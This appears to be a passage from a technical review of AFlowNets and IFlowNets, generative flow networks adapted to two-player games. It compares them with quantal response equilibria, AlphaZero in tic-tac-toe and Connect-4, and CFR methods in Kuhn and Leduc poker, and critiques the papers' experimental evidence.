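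For tic-tac-toe, the bound is tight enough to be useful. Every opening move leads to a draw under perfect play, so the first possible mistake comes when eight squares are empty. At most 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 sequences of moves can follow it, and log 5,040 is about 8.5. Better and worse outcomes differ by at least 1 on the scale above, so when λ is above 8.5, the most probable move in the exact solution is always a minimax move. For Connect-4, which has seven columns and up to 42 moves, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 80. The largest λ in the paper is 15, so an agent may still play Connect-4 well, but this argument doesn't rule out mistakes.

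### Players who expect mistakes

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) models players who make mistakes. Each player follows a quantal response, a choice rule under which moves with higher expected payoffs are more likely but not certain. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies in which every player responds this way to the others. In the common logit version, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(μv), where v is its expected payoff and μ measures the player's precision. As the errors go to zero, the logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its policy alone.

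In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) extended the model to games with several turns. Their agent quantal response equilibrium treats each decision as if a separate agent made it. In experiments on the centipede game, where two people take turns deciding whether to end the game, it could account for behaviour that earlier work had attributed to altruism.

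Jiralerspong and colleagues describe AFlowNets as a form of agent quantal response. They show that G, which player 1 uses to rate a move, is the expected unadjusted reward if the opponent follows its actual policy and player 1 chooses all its own later moves uniformly at random. The same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed.

The assumption matters when winning requires precise play. Suppose a player can take a draw now or enter a line where, on each of its next two turns, only one of seven moves wins and the other six lose. The opponent's replies are all forced. At λ = 2, the AFlowNet values this line at 0.283 and the draw at 1, so it enters the line 22% of the time. A logit player with μ = 2 and payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 enters it 75% of the time, because it would find the right moves with probabilities of 86% and 90%. At λ = 10, the AFlowNet's value for the line rises to about 450,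 and it almost always enters.

AFlowNets also treat an opponent's mistakes differently than logit players do. In the game with moves a and b, the AFlowNet plays a in 21% of games, whereas a logit player with μ = 2 would play it in 13%. The AFlowNet averages exponential rewards rather than outcomes, so the opponent's blunders after a account for half of the move's value, even though they happen only 2% of the time.

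Sokota and colleagues describe quantal response equilibria as Nash equilibria with a bonus for random choices. In the agent version, a player counts the bonus for its current choice but leaves bonuses for later choices out of the value of a move. They distinguish the agent version from what they call MiniMaxEnt equilibria, where the value of a move includes those later bonuses. AFlowNets with branch-adjusted rewards belong with MiniMaxEnt equilibria, except that they measure randomness by closeness to uniform play.

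The match is exact for the equilibrium in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. There, each player pays a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from a reference policy, and one player's penalty counts in the other's favour. If the references are uniform, the players take turns and the final payoffs are λ, 0 and −λ, a penalty weight of 1 gives

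V(s) = log of the mean of exp V(s′) where player 1 moves,

V(s) = −log of the mean of exp(−V(s′)) where player 2 moves.

Setting V = log G turns these into the arithmetic and harmonic means. In the small game, the expected log-reward after move a is −1.928. Player 2 incurs a penalty of 0.603 for choosing so far from uniformly, which raises player 1's value to −1.325, or log 0.266.

This equilibrium predates AFlowNets. In *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018) used the same kind of values with uniform reference policies, proved that they are unique and recovered perfect zero-sum play as a limit. They wanted computer opponents that human players could beat, so they gave each side its own precision. The AFlowNet training rule requires the same λ for both sides because the two unadjusted rewards must multiply to 1. The main novelty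 of AFlowNets is finding the equilibrium by checking one equation over a complete game.

### Samplers that cooperate

*A Theory of Multi-Agent Generative Flow Networks* (Brunswic, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that work together. The agents act at the same time, each using its own observations, and receive one shared reward for the final state. As in the original GFlowNets, the goal is to reach final states with probability proportional to the reward. One of the paper's methods treats the joint flow as the product of the agents' separate flows, so the computation needed for training grows linearly with the number of agents rather than exponentially. This approximation can fail if the agents' actions interact strongly or if the shared reward does not split into a product of individual rewards.

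A product of flows appears in both theories. For cooperating agents, it represents the distribution they are trying to sample from, but in a zero-sum AFlowNet it equals the probability of a position under random play, so it doesn't indicate who is winning.

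## How well it plays: tic-tac-toe, Connect-4 and poker

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a computer to work out the exact equilibrium, so Jiralerspong and colleagues could test directly whether training finds it. They trained one EFlowNet to play a single side against an opponent that moved uniformly at random, a second to play both sides against the same opponent, and an AFlowNet to play against itself. The learned flows approached the exact ones in all three cases. The AFlowNet stopped losing to a random player in under 5,000 training steps. The average error in its flows kept falling substantially for another 20,000, so it evidently ranked the moves well long before it had learned their exact values.

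The two EFlowNets had also learned their flows correctly, but that did not make them robust players. Against a random opponent, an EFlowNet with branch-adjusted rewards rates a position by the average reward over games in which both sides move at random. Suppose it can take a draw or make a risky move to which the opponent has five replies, one that wins for the opponent and four that lose. At λ = 2, the EFlowNet values the risky move at 5.94 and the draw at 1, so it favors the risky move. An AFlowNet models the opponent as trying to win, so it values the same move at only 0.63 and favors the draw.

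### Speed and strength in tic-tac-toe

Jiralerspong and colleagues compared programs using Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, and set the random player's rating at 0. An AFlowNet trained with expected detailed balance, one move at a time, took 558 seconds to reach a rating of 51. AlphaZero with tree search reached 46 in 38 seconds. These times cover only the start of learning. In the standard Elo formula, a rating of 50 corresponds to an expected score of about 57% against random play, and the finished agents had ratings of around 350. The AFlowNet needed about 50,000 training steps to reach a rating similar to AlphaZero's after 5,000 to 10,000 steps.

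Trajectory balance removed most of this gap. It was about ten times faster than expected detailed balance and roughly as fast as AlphaZero. Its final ratings were slightly lower, at 338 instead of 363 for λ = 10. With λ = 15, its rating was only 231, with an error margin of 91. The wide margin suggests that some training runs went badly, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which says that λ made little difference to these agents.

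Jiralerspong and colleagues also used tic-tac-toe to test deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to predict the return from each move, and an entropy-regularised version of them. They measured how often each program chose a minimax move and how often it lost to a random player. Artman, Di and Perkins (2026), whose paper *IFlowNets* extends AFlowNets to poker, describe AFlowNets as matching or beating DQN and other standard reinforcement-learning methods. But Jiralerspong and colleagues warn that such methods are hard to get working in self-play, so a weak DQN result may reflect that difficulty more than any strength of AFlowNets.

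In the tic-tac-toe tournament, almost every game between an AFlowNet and AlphaZero with search was a draw, as expected between good players. AlphaZero did worse without search. When the AFlowNet with λ = 10, trained with expected detailed balance, moved first against this version, it averaged 45 out of 50 points. Each match had 25 games, with two points for a win and one for a draw. The second player can always force a draw in tic-tac-toe, so AlphaZero without search lost games it could have drawn.

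### Connect-4

In Connect-4, two players take turns dropping pieces into seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has too many positions to calculate the AFlowNet equilibrium, but some programs play it perfectly. Jiralerspong and colleagues used one to grade an AFlowNet's moves on 10,240 randomly generated boards. After three hours of training on one graphics card, the AFlowNet chose an optimal move on more than 80% of the boards.

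The solver's standard is strict in that only the quickest win or the slowest loss counts as optimal. A move that wins a little later is an "inaccuracy", while one that turns a won position into a draw or a loss is a "blunder". Still, an 80% success rate allows for many errors over a whole game. A player with an independent 80% chance of finding the best move each time would find 15 in a row only 3.5% of the time. Random boards may also be easier or harder than the positions that arise between competent players.

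The ratings rose with λ, from 1,191 at λ = 2 to 1,700 at λ = 10 and 1,835 at λ = 15. The two stronger versions rated about 800 points above AlphaZero, but the match results depend on whether AlphaZero used its tree search during play. The table gives the AFlowNet's average score out of 50 over three training runs.

| λ | Moving first, AlphaZero without search | Moving second, AlphaZero without search | Moving first, AlphaZero with search | Moving second, AlphaZero with search |
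|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 32 | 27 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 15 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 31.3 |

Without search, AlphaZero scored no points. With search, it came close to the AFlowNet with λ = 2, and it took 18.7 of the 50 points when it moved first against the one with λ = 15. A rating lead of 800 points corresponds to an expected score of 99%. Against AlphaZero with search, the AFlowNet with λ = 10 scored 96%, while the one with λ = 15 scored 81% even though its rating was higher.

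Jiralerspong and colleagues suggest that a large λ may encourage risky play, since the version with λ = 15 did better moving first than moving second. The theory gives little support for this, because the exact solution approaches minimax play as λ grows. Uneven training is at least as plausible an explanation. The three runs averaged 31.3 with a standard deviation of 16.2, so they produced very different players.

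### How strong was the AlphaZero opponent?

The opponent was an open-source program that follows the AlphaZero method, not DeepMind's own system. In Connect-4, up to 49 positions are possible two moves ahead, so the program's 25 search simulations per move could not visit them all.

The match results also show how weak AlphaZero was. Connect-4 is a solved game in which the first player can always force a win. When AlphaZero moved first and used search against the AFlowNet with λ = 10, it lost all 25 games in each of the three runs, so it must have given up a winning position in every game. The AFlowNets made such mistakes too. When the versions with λ = 10 and λ = 15 played each other, each averaged 16.7 points when moving first.

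That average came with a standard deviation of 28.9, which is possible only if the first player won all 25 games in one run and lost all 25 in the other two. The 25 games in each run were probably identical. In tournaments, an AFlowNet always plays its most probable move, so two of them repeat the same game whenever they meet. AlphaZero without search probably did the same, since it too won or lost whole matches. The paper does not discuss this, but if so, the perfect scores against AlphaZero without search rest on about six different games for each λ, one for each combination of training run and first player. Matches against AlphaZero with search had more varied scores, so they probably provide more independent evidence.

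AFlowNet and AlphaZero also trained on different amounts of data in the same number of steps. In Connect-4, each AFlowNet step used 1,024 complete games, or about 30,000 positions if a game lasts about 30 moves, while each AlphaZero step used 512 positions. The programs differed too in how many examples they gathered and kept in each round.

Jiralerspong and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make a direct comparison difficult. For tic-tac-toe, they argue that the comparison favours AlphaZero because only AlphaZero used tree search, and they note that they tested neither an AFlowNet with search nor an AlphaZero trained without it. Their argument is fair for the matches in which AlphaZero searched, but it does not show that AlphaZero had enough training or search to play well. These results from 2023 and 2024 show that an AFlowNet can learn to play respectable Connect-4 without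 search and beat one modest version of AlphaZero. Supporting a claim about the AlphaZero method in general would require testing against an opponent that at least wins most games when it moves first.

Adding search to an AFlowNet looks feasible. *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) adapted an entropy-regularised tree search to ordinary GFlowNets. The search let GFlowNets learn from fewer samples and made the samples of already trained models more accurate. These models had no opponent, so it is unknown whether the gain carries over to games.

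### Hidden cards and information sets

Jiralerspong and colleagues named chess, Go and games with incomplete information as future work. Artman and colleagues took up games with incomplete information in *IFlowNets*, which they presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025 and posted in August 2026.

In poker, a player who holds a Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has a Jack or a King, so the player has to treat these two states of the game alike. Game theorists call a group of states that a player cannot tell apart an information set. A policy assigns one set of action probabilities to each information set instead of to each state.

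Poker's hidden cards undermine the backward calculation that gives an AFlowNet its unique equilibrium. In Connect-4, the right move depends only on what can happen next. In poker, it also depends on what has already happened, because an opponent who bets is more likely to hold a good card. How much more likely depends on the opponent's policy, which depends on the player's own.

Artman and colleagues first tried to extend the EFlowNet approach directly. They defined the flow of an information set as the sum of the flows of its states and set the flow of each move to its average over those states, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an information set might have two equally likely states. In the first, move *a* has a flow of 4 and move *b* has a flow of 2. In the second, both moves have a flow of 1. The information set then has a flow of 8, and the average flow is 2.5 for *a* and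 1.5 for *b*. The moves' probabilities would be 2.5/8 and 1.5/8, which add up to only one half.

The general proof is that, with positive flows, an average can equal a sum only if every state has probability 1, which is impossible with two or more states. IFlowNets therefore also add the flows for each move. In the example, the flows total 5 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so the policy chooses them with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8. When every information set contains just one state, the equations reduce to those of an EFlowNet.

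The proof rules out using a sum on one side of the equation and an average on the other, but it doesn't rule out averaging on both sides. One could also define the flow of the information set as an average, which is 4 here, and get the same probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8. The two approaches differ when one hidden state is more likely than the other. If the first state has a probability of 0.9, averaging gives *a* a probability of 0.66, while the sum still gives 0.625 because it weights both states equally.

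A further difficulty concerns the training rule, which applies trajectory balance to information sets. Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, is enough to show it. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card, and a bet costs one more chip. Suppose player 1 has bet and player 2 holds the Queen. If player 2 folds, player 1 wins one chip. If player 2 calls, player 1 wins two chips with the King and loses two with the Jack. The rewards are exponentials of these payoffs, and for a given deal the equations for folding and calling differ only in player 2's last move and the reward. They require

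P(fold) × e¹ = P(call) × e² if player 1 has the King,

P(fold) × e¹ = P(call) × e⁻² if player 1 has the Jack.

To satisfy both equations, Player 2 would have to fold 73% of the time against the King and 5% of the time against the Jack, without knowing which card it faces. No policy can do this, so the loss cannot reach zero on every path. The compromise that training reaches depends on how often each deal appears in the stored games. Jiralerspong and colleagues set out to remove this same flaw from stochastic GFlowNets. The calculation follows from the published training rule but does not appear in the paper by Artman and colleagues, who present the rule as valid for information sets.

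### Results in poker

Training on an unsatisfiable equation can still produce useful results, as it did for stochastic GFlowNets on peptides, so the experiments matter. Artman and colleagues first tested IFlowNets on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. They report that IFlowNets found the Nash equilibrium, which is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. This is surprising because they connect the method with quantal response equilibria. At the Nash equilibrium, all three moves have the same expected payoff, so a logit player would choose them equally often. They leave studying this connection to future work.

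The poker experiments measured exploitability, which is how much a player loses on average to an opponent that knows its policy and plays the best possible response. They used the OpenSpiel software library, which averages this loss over both seats, so exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The methods compared included two versions of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard approach to poker that tracks how much better each move would have done, called its regret, and shifts play towards moves with high regret. Outcome-sampling CFR learns from a single sampled game at a time, while Deep CFR replaces the stored regrets with neural networks. A third method, neural fictitious self-play, trains a network to respond to the opponent's average past play.

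Each method ran for 10,000 iterations.

| Method | Exploitability, Kuhn | Iterations per second, Kuhn | Exploitability, Leduc | Iterations per second, Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFlowNet | 0.087 | 340 | 1.287 | 55 |
| Outcome-sampling CFR | 0.068 | 1,211 | 2.725 | 7.62 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.417 | 0.35 | 2.691 | 0.09 |
| Deep CFR | 0.451 | 0.008 | 1.431 | 0.01 |

In Kuhn poker, the IFlowNet came close to outcome-sampling CFR but ran at less than a third of its speed. It also beat the two neural methods, but this means little because neither had learned much after 10,000 iterations. Deep CFR was about as exploitable as a player who chooses every move at random, whose exploitability in this game is 0.458, and neural fictitious self-play did only slightly better.

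Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds of betting, with a shared card revealed in between. The IFlowNet was the fastest method and had the lowest exploitability, but its exploitability of 1.287 is still far from equilibrium play. Artman and colleagues describe the payoffs as 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, which could not produce an exploitability above 1. The figures must therefore be in chips, as in OpenSpiel, with each player putting in one chip at the start. All four methods were more exploitable than a player who never bets and folds to every bet, since that player would lose exactly one chip each hand, for an exploitability of 1.

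Running every method for the same number of iterations also makes the ranking hard to interpret, because an iteration is a different amount of work for each method. For outcome-sampling CFR, 10,000 iterations can mean as few as 10,000 sampled games. At the reported speeds, the IFlowNet's Leduc run took about three minutes and Deep CFR's took more than eleven days. Artman and colleagues call their results preliminary and give no error margins for the poker scores. A more informative comparison would give each method the same computing time and continue until the best score was close to zero.
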